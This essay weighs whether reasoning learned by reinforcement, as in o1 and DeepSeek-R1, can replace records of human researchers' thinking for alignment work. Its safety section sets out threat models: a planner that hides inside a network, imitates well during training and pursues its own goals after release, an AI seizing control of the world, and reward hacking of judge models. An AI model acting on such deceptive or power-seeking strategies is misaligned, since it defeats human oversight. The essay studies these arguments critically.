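# Whether reasoning learned by reinforcement can replace records of how human researchers think

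## What it means to imitate a researcher, and what reasoning models changed

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Now that language models can write prose and program, some alignment researchers hope to hand part of their work to them. One proposal for doing this safely is to train a model to imitate human researchers step by step, using *process records*. These are records of a person's reasoning made during the work, such as a notebook, a series of drafts, a tape of someone thinking aloud, or an abandoned attempt. A finished paper is not a process record, because its author writes it after the thinking is done.

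Since late 2024, AI companies have released *reasoning models*, language models trained to write out long reasoning, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Developers taught these models to reason largely by rewarding correct final answers, and seem to have used few or no process records from people. If a model can learn to think productively without a person to copy, recording researchers at work may be unnecessary, depending on what the records are for.

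### What a finished paper leaves out

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Preparing for AI assisted alignment research we need data* sets out the proposal most directly. Written when GPT-3 was still a natural example of a language model, it asks alignment researchers to start saving the intermediate products of their work so that later models can learn from them. These range from document version histories and chat messages, which take no extra work to produce, to recorded meetings, screen captures, keystrokes and spoken commentary. One suggested training task is to show a model a half-edited document and have it predict what the author will delete or insert next. Neel Nanda, who had filmed himself working on a small research problem, estimated that narrating his thoughts would make an hour's ordinary work take only 10 to 20% longer.

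The post favors imitation over reward because a model that tries to do what a human would do seems less likely to deceive people or exploit flaws in a reward. The drawback is that an imitator probably levels off at or below human ability. The post predicts that the gain will come from speed and from running many copies.

Why not train on the papers, which already exist? Years of thought can go into ten pages, and most of it never reaches them. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, drew up a comparison between an ordinary research paper and a running report of a project. Papers, on their account, typically give no detailed report of setbacks, concentrate on what succeeded, and often share only final results. The running report keeps the failures, the interim data, the reasons for decisions and the sources of ideas. An invented example shows the difference. Here is a result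 as a paper might give it:

> We train a linear probe on the activations of layer 14 to tell true statements from false ones. On a test set balanced for sentence length, the probe is right 81% of the time. The same probe on a network with random weights is right 52% of the time.

And here is the same result in the researcher's notebook:

> I wanted to know if the model can tell when it's bluffing, but I had no idea how to label bluffing, so I fell back on true/false statements, which I can label. A probe on the last layer got 98%, which is far too good, so something was leaking. I read through its mistakes, and nearly all of them were short falsehoods. Then I realized I'd made the false statements longer by adding a clause, so the probe was counting words. I rewrote 400 statements to match lengths, and the last layer dropped to 66%. I nearly stopped there, but I tried every other layer, mostly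 out of stubbornness, and the best was layer 14, at 81%. Someone will ask if the 81% is real, so I tried random weights and got 52%. I believe the result now, but the bluffing question is still open.

The paragraph and the notebook agree on every number they share. But the paragraph omits the question the researcher started with and gave up, the order in which things happened, and the researcher's suspicion of the 98% score, which is arguably the most valuable research skill in the episode. A model trained on many such paragraphs would learn that papers mention balancing for length, but it would much less often see a good researcher distrust a good result. The notebook also shows that layer 14 was the best of many layers, which a careful reader of the paper would want to know.

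### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, offered money for process records from people running a text adventure game rather than doing research. MIRI (2021) wanted to test the hypothesis that training language models to produce "visible thoughts" makes them more understandable, "and perhaps also more capable, though this is not the goal". It chose a game because language models of the day already wrote passable English paragraphs, and an introspective author can explain fairly easily why the next paragraph of a story should go the way it does.

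In these games a player types actions and a dungeon master, the narrator who invents the world, describes what happens. MIRI asked for "runs" of about 1,000 steps. Each step began with the dungeon master's thoughts, which averaged about 250 words. Next came a prompt of about 50 words that the player would see, the player's action in 2 to 20 words, and an outcome that made the action part of the story. Authors used different marks for reasoning inside the fictional world, called "Watsonian" after the narrator of the Sherlock Holmes stories, and reasoning about the story as a story, called "Doylist" after Arthur Conan Doyle, who wrote them. They put facts to remember later in another kind of bracket. They could also use braces for moments when the dungeon master notices that the plot has stalled and has to go back.

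In MIRI's sample, a student at a magical academy hears a shout. According to the thoughts, it comes from Morven, a fire mage who has just found a zombie and is about to attack it. The student's roommate recognises the voice but does not know about the zombie. The player reads only the roommate's worried remark that Morven may be about to set the academy on fire. MIRI stressed that the thoughts had to help construct the text, and that explanations written afterwards were not acceptable.

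MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs that met its standard, and a further $1 million for a batch of 100, so $1.2 million in all. It reckoned a full run at roughly 300,000 words and two months of a skilled author's time, which makes the first prizes worth just under seven cents a word. A hundred runs would come to about 30 million words and 20 author-years. With that dataset MIRI planned to retrain a large model such as GPT-3 in two modes, one that predicts the next thought from the story so far and one that predicts the next prompt from the story plus a thought. Success would mean that an untrained observer could read the thoughts and foresee where the story was going, or could edit a thought and get a correspondingly different story. (Whether predicted thoughts need have anything to do with how the model produces the story is a separate difficulty, and readers raised it at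 once.)

The writing went slowly. MIRI had already tried the project privately in mid-2021 and gone public because progress was too slow. In January 2022 it accepted a first partial run of 266 steps and set the payment at $5,320. From March 2023 it paid new authors $10 a step, or about $10,000 for a full run, half the original prize. It stopped recruiting writers that October and closed the project in May 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that it had hoped for a new kind of dataset and for someone able to build an organisation around it, and that "neither hope played out". The field had also changed, and data that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful two years later. The closing notice gives no results from the training planned for the second half of the project, so we can learn a good deal from the project about what process records cost, but not whether they work.

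MIRI's instructions told writers that they need not justify everything. In the worked example, the dungeon master decides in the thoughts that a magical creature will appear, but it becomes a centaur only in the prompt, and nothing in the record explains why. Even a record written to expose the author's thinking has gaps where the author simply had an idea, which is relevant to every later proposal of this kind.

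### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture, a London start-up, proposed making human-like thinking a design requirement for AI systems. Its *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes AI that solves a task using the same reasoning processes people use, in language the user can read and correct. The aim was a *bounded* system, one whose abilities its builders can predict and cap, which the company considered a much easier target than a fully aligned general intelligence.

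Conjecture's main design rules were that builders should avoid unlimited scaling, autonomous agents, large black boxes, and end-to-end optimisation of a whole chain of behaviour without supervision. Conjecture wanted a library of human-level components instead of one powerful model, with each component trained for a specific, predictable job and a person in the loop. If that worked, the main remaining danger would be misuse, since the builders would know what the system was going to do and why.

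Cognitive Emulation's builders would write human reasoning into the structure of the system, whereas the plan to record researchers would have a model absorb it from examples. Both assume that people can trust a process they recognise. The fourth prohibition, on end-to-end optimisation, matters most for reasoning models, because the method behind them comes close to what Conjecture wanted to rule out. Conjecture objected that such optimisation produces goals and behaviour through a process nobody understands.

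### Three ways to train on reasoning

*Imitation learning* trains a model to predict what a demonstrator wrote or did next. For text, the model reads a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The training loss for a passage x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is

L = − [ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) ]

so the model pays a penalty at each token, small if it gave the actual next token a high probability and large if it did not. Suppose it has read "98%. Far too" in the notebook above. If it gives "good" a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gives "good" one chance in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. Training nudges the model's internal numbers to bring the total down. A *base model* is a language model with this training only, on a huge stock of general text. The loss contains no term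 for whether the researcher was right. The abandoned attempts count as much, word for word, as the steps that worked.

*Outcome reinforcement learning* needs no demonstrator. It needs questions and some way of scoring answers, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Give the model a question and let it write several reasoning traces, each ending in an answer.
2. Score the final answers, for example 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
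3. Make the traces that scored above the average for that question more probable, and the others less probable.
4. Repeat with the changed model, over a great many questions.

In a common form of step 3, each trace y gets a weight equal to its score r minus the average score r̄, and training moves the model in the direction of

Σ (r − r̄) ∇ log p(y | question)

where ∇ log p(y | question) is the change in the model's internal numbers that would make that trace more probable. Take four traces of which one reaches the right answer. The average score is 0.25, so the successful trace gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Every step of the successful trace shares in the credit, including any that were mistaken or irrelevant. And if all four traces fail, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. So the method can only strengthen behaviour that the model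 already shows now and then. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, describes the process in similar terms: the models "lightly search over behavior space", and training makes whatever goes along with correct answers more likely.

*Distillation* is imitation learning with another model as the demonstrator. One model generates the traces, and a second model learns to predict them token by token, with the same loss L as above.

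All three methods adjust the probability of pieces of text. They differ in who wrote the text and in what determines how much weight it gets. Hybrids also exist, such as the simplest scheme in *o1 a technical primer*, which discusses how OpenAI might have trained its first reasoning model. This scheme samples many attempts, keeps those that pass a checker, and trains on them with the ordinary imitation loss. The primer says that calling this reinforcement learning is a bit of a stretch.

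### Visible thoughts by another road

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and change approach when stuck. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem.

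The following month, Giambattista Parascandolo, one of the researchers behind o1, described how OpenAI had developed it in the company's public talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). In 2021 he had asked GPT-3 how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sells if it sells 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilograms a bag. GPT-3 answered 46, which is the number of bags. When he told it to think first, it calculated 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, then added them to get 322. A base model could therefore reason a little when asked, but not for long or reliably. Good examples to train on were scarce because "people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere". He and others had hoped to solve this by letting the model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

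MIRI had tried to solve the same shortage by paying writers to produce the missing text, while OpenAI found a way to do without most of it. Three years after MIRI announced the Visible Thoughts Project, a reader commented on the announcement that language models with visible thoughts now existed, and doubted that training on thought-annotated texts had produced them.

Not everyone read o1 that way at the time. Qin and colleagues had two doctoral candidates in mathematics go through o1's published traces, and concluded that its strength lay in learning from whole explorations, including wrong turns. They considered four ways to produce such material, one of which was to document carefully how people solve problems, but admitted that they could not verify their account of why o1 worked. Simonds and Lau (2024), in *REL*, attributed the weakness of other models to a shortage of high-quality reasoning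 in their training data and proposed to supply "worked solutions". Both groups saw o1 as a reason to produce more process data. These were outsiders' guesses, since OpenAI had published neither its training data nor its method in detail. Noam Brown of OpenAI gave a conflicting account, quoted in *o1 a technical primer*, in which the team had been planning how to bring about such behaviour when the model began to show it without their help.

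DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with downloadable weights, made the reinforcement-learning account much harder to doubt but also showed that it needs some qualification. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since revised to cover the model, DeepSeek began from a base model whose training text already included written-out reasoning. The final system combined reinforcement learning with imitation of synthetic (model-written) traces. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reports that, for o1, OpenAI also created a lot of training data showing longer and more sophisticated reasoning, although the article gives the new training process most of the credit. So the commenter's doubt was mostly right but slightly oversimplified. These models did learn from written thoughts, but they seem not to have needed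 people to write down a large stock of new ones for the purpose.

### Two jobs for a process record

People wanted process records for different reasons. Qin and colleagues hoped the records would make models capable of scientific discovery. MIRI put understanding first and mentioned capability in a parenthesis. The forum post on alignment data argued both that records would make a model better at research and that a model that copies people would be less likely to turn on them.

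The first job, then, is to supply *competence*. A record does this if a model trained on it does better research than it otherwise would. Whether it does is an empirical question, and reinforcement learning is an obvious alternative to such records, at least where someone can score the results. Companies already use reasoning models on alignment problems that can be scored. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6, each with a workspace, a forum shared with the other copies and a server that returned a numerical score for each idea. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used such systems to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks can measure, and compared them with 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours. Much alignment research has no such score, and it is less obvious that reinforcement learning can supply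 the competence there.

The second job is to supply grounds for trust, which depend on where the reasoning came from as well as how good it is. Knowing that a model learned its habits by copying careful people gives us a reason, perhaps a weak one, to expect it to keep behaving as they do. A model that learned its habits by searching for whatever earns a reward doesn't give us that reason, however well it performs, though it may give us others. OpenAI argued in its announcement that o1's trace lets overseers "read the mind" of the model, assuming the trace is *legible* (a competent reader can follow it) and *faithful* (it states the considerations that determined the answer). A high score on a mathematics exam is not evidence of either property. Human process records need the same scrutiny, since MIRI's instructions let an author introduce a centaur without writing down where the idea came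 from.

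## The safety argument for imitating researchers, premise by premise

The case for trusting a model because it copies careful people rests on four premises:

1. The researchers it imitates would not knowingly do serious harm.
2. The model's behaviour stays close to theirs in the situations where people use it.
3. It stays close in the steps of the work as well as in the final output, so that readers can check the work and the model handles unfamiliar cases as a person would.
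4. The imitation is good enough to contribute to the research.

If premises 1 and 2 hold, the model will rarely do serious harm on purpose, but it can still make honest mistakes. A careful researcher can publish a wrong result, and a perfect imitation of that researcher would do so just as often. This is one reason to want work that others can check.

Only part of the argument depends on process records. Premise 1 is a claim about people, so it doesn't need them. Premise 2 needs many examples of what researchers do, but papers, code and emails would be enough. Premise 3 does need process records, because a finished product doesn't show the steps that led to it. Premise 4 needs them only if a model can't learn the skill another way.

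Copying the steps can help with unfamiliar cases because many different procedures fit the same final outputs, and seeing the steps rules some of them out, provided that the model really uses the steps it writes. Suppose one model has learned from papers to balance test sentences for length, and another has learned from the invented notebook to treat a score that is far too good as suspect. The two models would behave alike on another experiment with sentences of uneven length. But if the next leak comes through the names of the data files, only the second model has learned something that helps.

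### The imitation bound

The *imitation bound* is the claim that a close enough imitator will rarely do what its demonstrator would rarely do. To state it exactly, let P be the probability distribution over everything the researcher might write or do in some situation, let Q be the model's distribution in the same situation, and let B be the set of outcomes that count as serious harm. The *KL divergence* measures how far Q lies from P:

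KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions agree, and it grows as the model gives too little probability to things the person does. The bound is

Q(B) ≤ P(B) + √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

and it takes three steps to derive:

1. Ignore everything about an outcome except whether it falls in B. Write p for P(B) and q for Q(B). Lumping outcomes together can only lower the divergence, so p log(p/q) + (1−p) log[(1−p)/(1−q)] ≤ KL(P‖Q).
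2. The left-hand side is always at least 2(p−q)². Both are zero when q = p. As q changes, the gap between them changes at the rate (q−p)[1/(q(1−q)) − 4]. Since q(1−q) never exceeds ¼, the square bracket is never negative, so the gap can't shrink as q moves away from p in either direction.
3. Hence 2(p−q)² ≤ KL(P‖Q). Divide by 2, take the square root and rearrange.

Mathematicians know this result as Pinsker's inequality. It fits imitation learning well, because the average training loss on fresh text from the researcher equals the researcher's own unpredictability plus KL(P‖Q). Lowering the loss therefore lowers the quantity in the bound. (Nobody can read the divergence off the loss, however, since nobody knows how unpredictable the researcher is.)

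The trouble is length. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the divergence of the whole is the sum of the average divergences at each step. Here is what that does to the bound:

| Divergence per step | Steps | Total divergence | Extra probability of harm the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ nats | 10,000 | 0.01 nats | about 7 percentage points |
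| 10⁻⁴ nats | 10,000 | 1 nat | about 71 percentage points |
| 0.01 nats | 1,000 | 10 nats | more than 100 points, so no limit at all |

A model that is off by a hundredth of a nat is already a good imitation. If the researcher is equally likely to write either of two words, a model that gives them 43% and 57% is off by about 0.01 nats. To be off by only a millionth of a nat, the model would have to assign 50.07% to a word whose true probability is 50%. Just detecting a difference that small would require watching the researcher face the same choice about two million times.

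Pinsker's inequality gives a looser bound than necessary when the researcher would never do the harmful thing. With p = 0, step 1 alone gives q ≤ 1 − e^(−KL), which is about 1% for the top row of the table and 99.995% for the bottom row. Better algebra can't lower that 1%, because a model could match the researcher perfectly except for a 1% chance of doing something terrible. Its total divergence would be 0.01 nats, the same as that of a model with thousands of tiny, harmless differences in phrasing.

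Imitating the steps of the work weakens the bound, if anything. A notebook is longer than the paper it produces, and the divergence over both together can't be smaller than the divergence over the paper alone. So the bound is no reason to include premise 3, whose value has to come from what readers can check and from how the model behaves in new cases.

Real models will differ from the researchers they imitate by far more than the bound allows. Most of the differences may be harmless, such as a duller example or a synonym. The case for trusting an imitator then depends on what kinds of errors it makes and whether they stay harmless in situations the training data did not cover.

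### A learner that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda looked for a stronger guarantee in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). They start from the problem that one mistake can take an imitator into situations its demonstrator never met, where it makes more mistakes. They cite Ross and Bagnell's earlier result that an imitator with an error rate of ε per step on the demonstrator's own path can make as many as T²ε errors when it acts alone for T steps. With an error rate of one in a million, that is one error in 1,000 steps. Earlier formal work made the problem easier by assuming that the world restarts after each run, but the world doesn't restart when a research project goes wrong.

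Their learner keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and updates a weight for each one by how well it predicts what the demonstrator does. It then acts like this:

1. Pick out the leading candidates, leaving aside any whose weight is tiny beside that of the better ones.
2. For each possible action, take the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it.
3. Choose an action with those lowest probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, so with the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to act instead.

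The learner therefore acts alone only in ways that have some probability for the demonstrator under every leading candidate. In a toy example, the demonstrator chooses restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and the learner has about half a million candidates. At one point the leading candidates gave one recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the learner used the lowest, 0.11. Over runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client ever quit.

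Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner questions the demonstrator less often over time, and its divergence from the demonstrator grows more slowly than the number of steps. They also prove that events extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the learner. They measure divergence as KL(Q‖P), where Q is the model's distribution and P is the person's, which is the opposite direction from the training loss. This direction is better for safety because the divergence is infinite if the model gives any probability to something the person would never do. In the ordinary direction, a 1% chance of such an action increases the divergence by only 0.01 nats.

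The guarantee is numerically weak, though. Suppose there are two possible actions, the true demonstrator starts with a generous weight of 1 in 100, and the cut-off for leading candidates is 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 steps, the theorem then allows a divergence of about 80 million nats. The toy learner did much better than such worst cases suggest, and Cohen and colleagues describe the dependence on the starting weight as a weakness that further work might reduce. They also require the true demonstrator to be among the candidates, and concede that this is often infeasible for a real person.

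In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper, readers questioned the true candidate's starting weight. One of them imagined a list of candidates in which all but one are treacherous. On one decision, unknown in advance, all the treacherous candidates recommend a catastrophe. On every other decision, only one of them disagrees with the true candidate, so each question eliminates only one candidate. The learner has to ask every time, and the number of questions grows in proportion to one over the true candidate's weight. The reader thought this weight would probably be below 2 to the power of minus 10¹⁴.

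Defenders of the paper replied that most wrong candidates would mispredict the very first paragraph, so half or more would drop out at each observation. The difficulty, they argued, would then depend on the weight of the treacherous candidates relative to the true one. Nobody in the discussion could say what that ratio is, and one participant thought there was a significant probability that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

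Unlike this learner, a language model trained on notebooks is a single network rather than a list of rival candidates, and it does not return control to the researcher when unsure. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a long initial period of watching the demonstrator would usually raise the weight the learner gives to the true candidate, and process records could presumably serve as that initial period. But the guarantee also requires a researcher who is available whenever the learner is unsure, which an archive of notebooks can't provide.

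### Could an imitator turn on the people it copies?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation without such a theorem. They argue mainly that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did so would accept human extinction. A model that took control and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one, but imitators are trained to be hard to tell apart from people. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term, including ones trained by reinforcement learning, which designers select for competence rather than likeness to people. They then respond to six arguments that an advanced imitator would be dangerous anyway.

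Three of these arguments depend on the imitator learning the wrong explanation for its data. David Krueger's post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* points out that a competent imitator of human decisions should learn something like the planning process behind them. In Cohen and Hutter's version, "achieve X" is often simpler than "achieve X as a human would", so the imitator may learn to plan optimally, and an optimal plan for almost anything starts by securing control of the world. They reply that a system clever enough to take over the world could distinguish human plans from optimal ones. No person has ever planned optimally in this sense. A model that planned like a human in most contexts but optimally in a few would be a needlessly complex explanation of the data.

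Gwern Branwen suggested that an imitator of text might conclude that it was in the middle of a story about a superintelligent AI and continue that story. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless someone sets it up deliberately, because the hypothesis that humans on Earth wrote the text is usually better, and it is also true. Even then, the imitator would write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. That reply doesn't apply to smaller harms that people do know how to cause. For example, a computer security researcher's notebook may well contain an attack that works.

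Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised the possibility that an imitator might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings in another world are feeding it its data. These beings would match human behaviour for a long time, then insert well-timed "mistakes" to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would first have to pick out our world and the exact place in it that the data comes from, so any hypothesis that includes them is more complicated than the same hypothesis without them. They add that if including the beings made a hypothesis simpler, we should suspect that such beings were behind our own experience.

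The remaining arguments concern a planner that forms inside the predictor. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, that whatever makes those decisions has a goal, and that control over humanity would help it reach that goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner has only ever affected a computation. It can explain everything it has observed by assuming that its choices matter only inside that computation, which is simpler than assuming that they also affect the outside world. Their reply is plausible for a network trained once on old human text, but would be less so if the training text included the outputs of earlier models and a record of what those outputs led to.

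In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a model that can simulate people reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter agree, but say that a planning routine only writes a plan into memory. They argue that the plan has no effect on the world unless another part of the system carries it out, and that the imitator needs the routine only to predict what a person would do.

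The argument most relevant to present methods comes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019). A planner inside the network might detect that it is in training, imitate people well so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursue its own goals after release. Cohen and Hutter observe that the original paper's examples are all reinforcement learners. They argue that in an imitator, some other part of the network must do the imitating, and the planner's only useful contribution during training is to approve the result, which takes no intelligence. Training would therefore tend to replace the planner with something that improves the predictions. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built and is complicated by parts of the network that share parameters.

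On balance, these replies make a hidden plot in a pure imitator look unlikely, though they are more convincing about the wrong explanations than about the planners. They are much less reassuring about ordinary wrongdoing, because some researchers fake data or hide embarrassing results, and a good imitation of researchers in general would sometimes do the same.

Matthew Barnett has also criticized the basic argument. When Grilo (2024) shared a draft of the paper in a forum post with the same title, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Barnett replied that he accepted the paper's conclusion but not its reasoning. He wrote that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to, and that we have "zero data" on what people would do with such power. He expects imitators to be safe because they will be weak, but he thinks relying on weakness is unsound in the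 long run. Grilo answered that few people want that much power, and that people usually acquire power gradually, so a good imitator would too. Barnett replied that people acquire power gradually because they can't do it faster.

Barnett seems right that records of people under constraint are weak evidence of what they would do without it. Process records have this limit too, since they come from researchers constrained by colleagues, employers and reviewers. Grilo is more convincing when he says that very few people would want everyone dead, including their own families, however much power they had.

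Another reader, Geoffrey Miller, objected that some people do want human extinction, or at least mass death, so the safety of an imitator depends on whom it imitates. For premise 1, choosing the demonstrators well does not seem enough to resolve this, because even the 30 million words MIRI hoped to buy would be a small addition to the general text a base model is trained on. The P in the imitation bound is meant to describe careful researchers, but the model's habits come partly from everyone else who wrote that text.

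### When the imitator has different abilities

Christiano had raised a more practical problem in *Against mimicry*, an early essay on Arbital. He considered a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. The copycat is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which is a simple and easily understood way to rule out most catastrophes.

Christiano first addresses some objections he thinks he can answer. One is that it's unclear what a person would do "in the AI's situation", since people don't run on computers. He proposes having the person operate the system by remote control, so that the person's outputs have the same format as the AI's. Another is that the person will know things the AI doesn't, but the AI only has to predict what the person will do from the information the AI has. If the person is bad at the task, the AI can imitate a person who has help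 from another AI. For research, premise 1 then has to be true of the helper as well as the researcher.

He could not answer the objection that people and machines are good at different things. Suppose a person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise lets the pile collapse. A robot learning from this person can stack the blocks too, but only in 10 seconds, which the person never takes. It can also let the pile collapse almost exactly as the person does. By many natural measures, including KL divergence, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, even though everyone would rather it stacked the blocks slowly. If Q is the robot's behavior and P is the person's, KL(Q‖P) is log 20, or about 3 nats, when the robot always fails. It is infinite if the robot stacks the blocks slowly even once in a thousand trials, because the person never does that.

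The same thing can happen with a notebook. A model can learn to write "far too good, so something was leaking" in the right places without knowing how to find a leak. The same model could perhaps find the leak by a method no researcher would have the patience for, such as rerunning the experiment 500 times with a different feature of the sentences removed each time. Imitation learning favours writing the familiar sentence over using such a method. It also leaves the model to guess what the researcher noticed but didn't write down, and a plausible guess may be the easiest way to keep the loss low. A reader who relies on premise 3 would then see a convincing imitation of careful work.

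*Against mimicry* concludes that training a model to imitate a person gives no real guarantee that it won't do things the person wouldn't do, and that we shouldn't even want such a guarantee. The model can't imitate the person perfectly, so its behaviour depends on how it approximates them. Christiano thought the sensible response, and the only one anybody understood at the time, was to return to maximising some score. He still wanted to try to repair direct imitation, because maximisation has its own dangers.

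### Imitations in situations no person has been in

Some supporters of imitation accept that matching a person closely during training is not enough. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* argues that a faithful model of a person automatically contains that person's values, but must keep acting as the person would in new circumstances and over long runs, which the post calls hard. The hoped-for result is an alignment researcher whom people have good reason to trust, and who becomes superhuman just by running faster as computers improve.

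But running faster already puts the imitation in a new situation. A person who thought a hundred times faster than everyone else would experience the wait for a colleague's next-day reply as more than three months. No process record shows how a good researcher behaves after such a wait, or whether they keep waiting for permission. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* shared another reader's concern that people themselves may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case a perfect imitation of them would be unsafe too. This concern is an objection to premise 1.

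Running many copies of a researcher makes rare harms more frequent. If a researcher would deliberately do something seriously harmful once in 10,000 working years, then 10,000 perfect copies working at human speed would together do so about once a year. Imperfect copies are worse, because divergence adds up over copies just as it does over steps. A thousand separate runs at 0.01 nats each add up to 10 nats, so the bound no longer limits the chance that at least one of them goes wrong. The copies would also share blind spots, so when checking one another's work they are more likely to miss the same mistake than researchers with different educations.

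Long projects pose another difficulty, because people learn as they work. A researcher who has spent six months on a problem understands it in ways that a newcomer with the notes does not. A model whose parameters are fixed after training can learn during a project only from the text in its context. The developers could keep training it by imitation, but they would need records of people learning over months, which are much scarcer than records of an afternoon's work. If they reward it for results instead, its behaviour no longer comes from imitation alone. They can't easily solve this by penalising the model for straying from a learned imitation of trusted people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this safeguard is unreliable for advanced agents.

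## Training on human reasoning and on model reasoning: what the comparisons found

*Checkable tasks*, where a program can readily mark the result right or wrong, make it easiest to test whether a model needs process records to become competent (premise 4). Examples include mathematics problems with numerical answers and programming problems with a set of tests. DeepSeek trained a model on such tasks to reason at length without first giving it examples to copy.

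### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek-R1, the finished product, was trained in several stages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was the cleaner experiment because its training applied outcome reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, without an imitation stage first.

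The reward had two equally weighted parts. One part rewarded a correct final answer, which a program checked against the known answer or, for code, by running it. The other rewarded putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network as a judge, because models in long training runs tend to exploit such judges. This is a form of *reward hacking*, earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend.

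At each training step, the model wrote 16 traces for each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million traces, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. When it answered each problem 16 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Both scores are far above the average human competitor's. The traces grew steadily longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its work, reconsidered earlier steps and tried other approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

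R1-Zero was given no demonstrations during this training, but its base model had already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning. The longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the base model's 14.8 trillion training tokens came from web pages and e-books, with a substantial amount of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may also have learned some reasoning from them.

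To test whether this mattered, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. It was released in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training data could not have included any reasoning model's traces. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. So a model can learn to reason this way without traces from other models, although the gain was much smaller than R1-Zero's.

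The method also needs a good base model. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed because the models' answers became longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. The company saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. Guo and colleagues conclude that the base model already has considerable potential for reasoning, and that developing it takes hard questions, a reliable checker and a lot of computing power rather than large amounts of human annotation.

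### DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding human reasoning

DeepSeek had two reasons for not starting with human examples. The first, which Guo and colleagues call a hypothesis, was that a model that copies people can do only about as well as they do and will not look for better ways of reasoning that no person uses. The second was that the answers people write for training often leave out the steps where they reflect on or check their work.

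The second reason is the same complaint that supporters of process records make about finished papers. It counts against worked solutions, the kind of human data DeepSeek could easily get, but a recording of someone thinking aloud would contain much of what those solutions leave out. Only the first reason applies to process records, and it matters less to people who want a model to stay close to human reasoning than to people who want the highest score.

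R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore made a seed set of a few thousand traces, and people did take part in this:

1. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each of several thousand questions, and DeepSeek kept those that were readable and had the correct answer.
2. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style.
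3. A language model used these as examples to rewrite more traces in the same way.
4. Annotators checked the results.

R1-Zero had already worked out the mathematics when the annotators edited its reasoning to sound more human. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the motive was mainly commercial, because users like reasoning that sounds like a person thinking. R1 often writes "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no pronoun. The preprint warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. The warning also matters to anyone who hopes that human-sounding reasoning is a sign of human-like reasoning, because much of the human sound in R1 came from editing.

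DeepSeek tested the model after each stage:

| Model | Score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| Base model, before R1-Zero's training | 15.6% |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% |
| R1 after imitating the seed set | 59.0% |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0% |
| R1 after imitating about 800,000 examples, mostly model-written reasoning | 78.1% |
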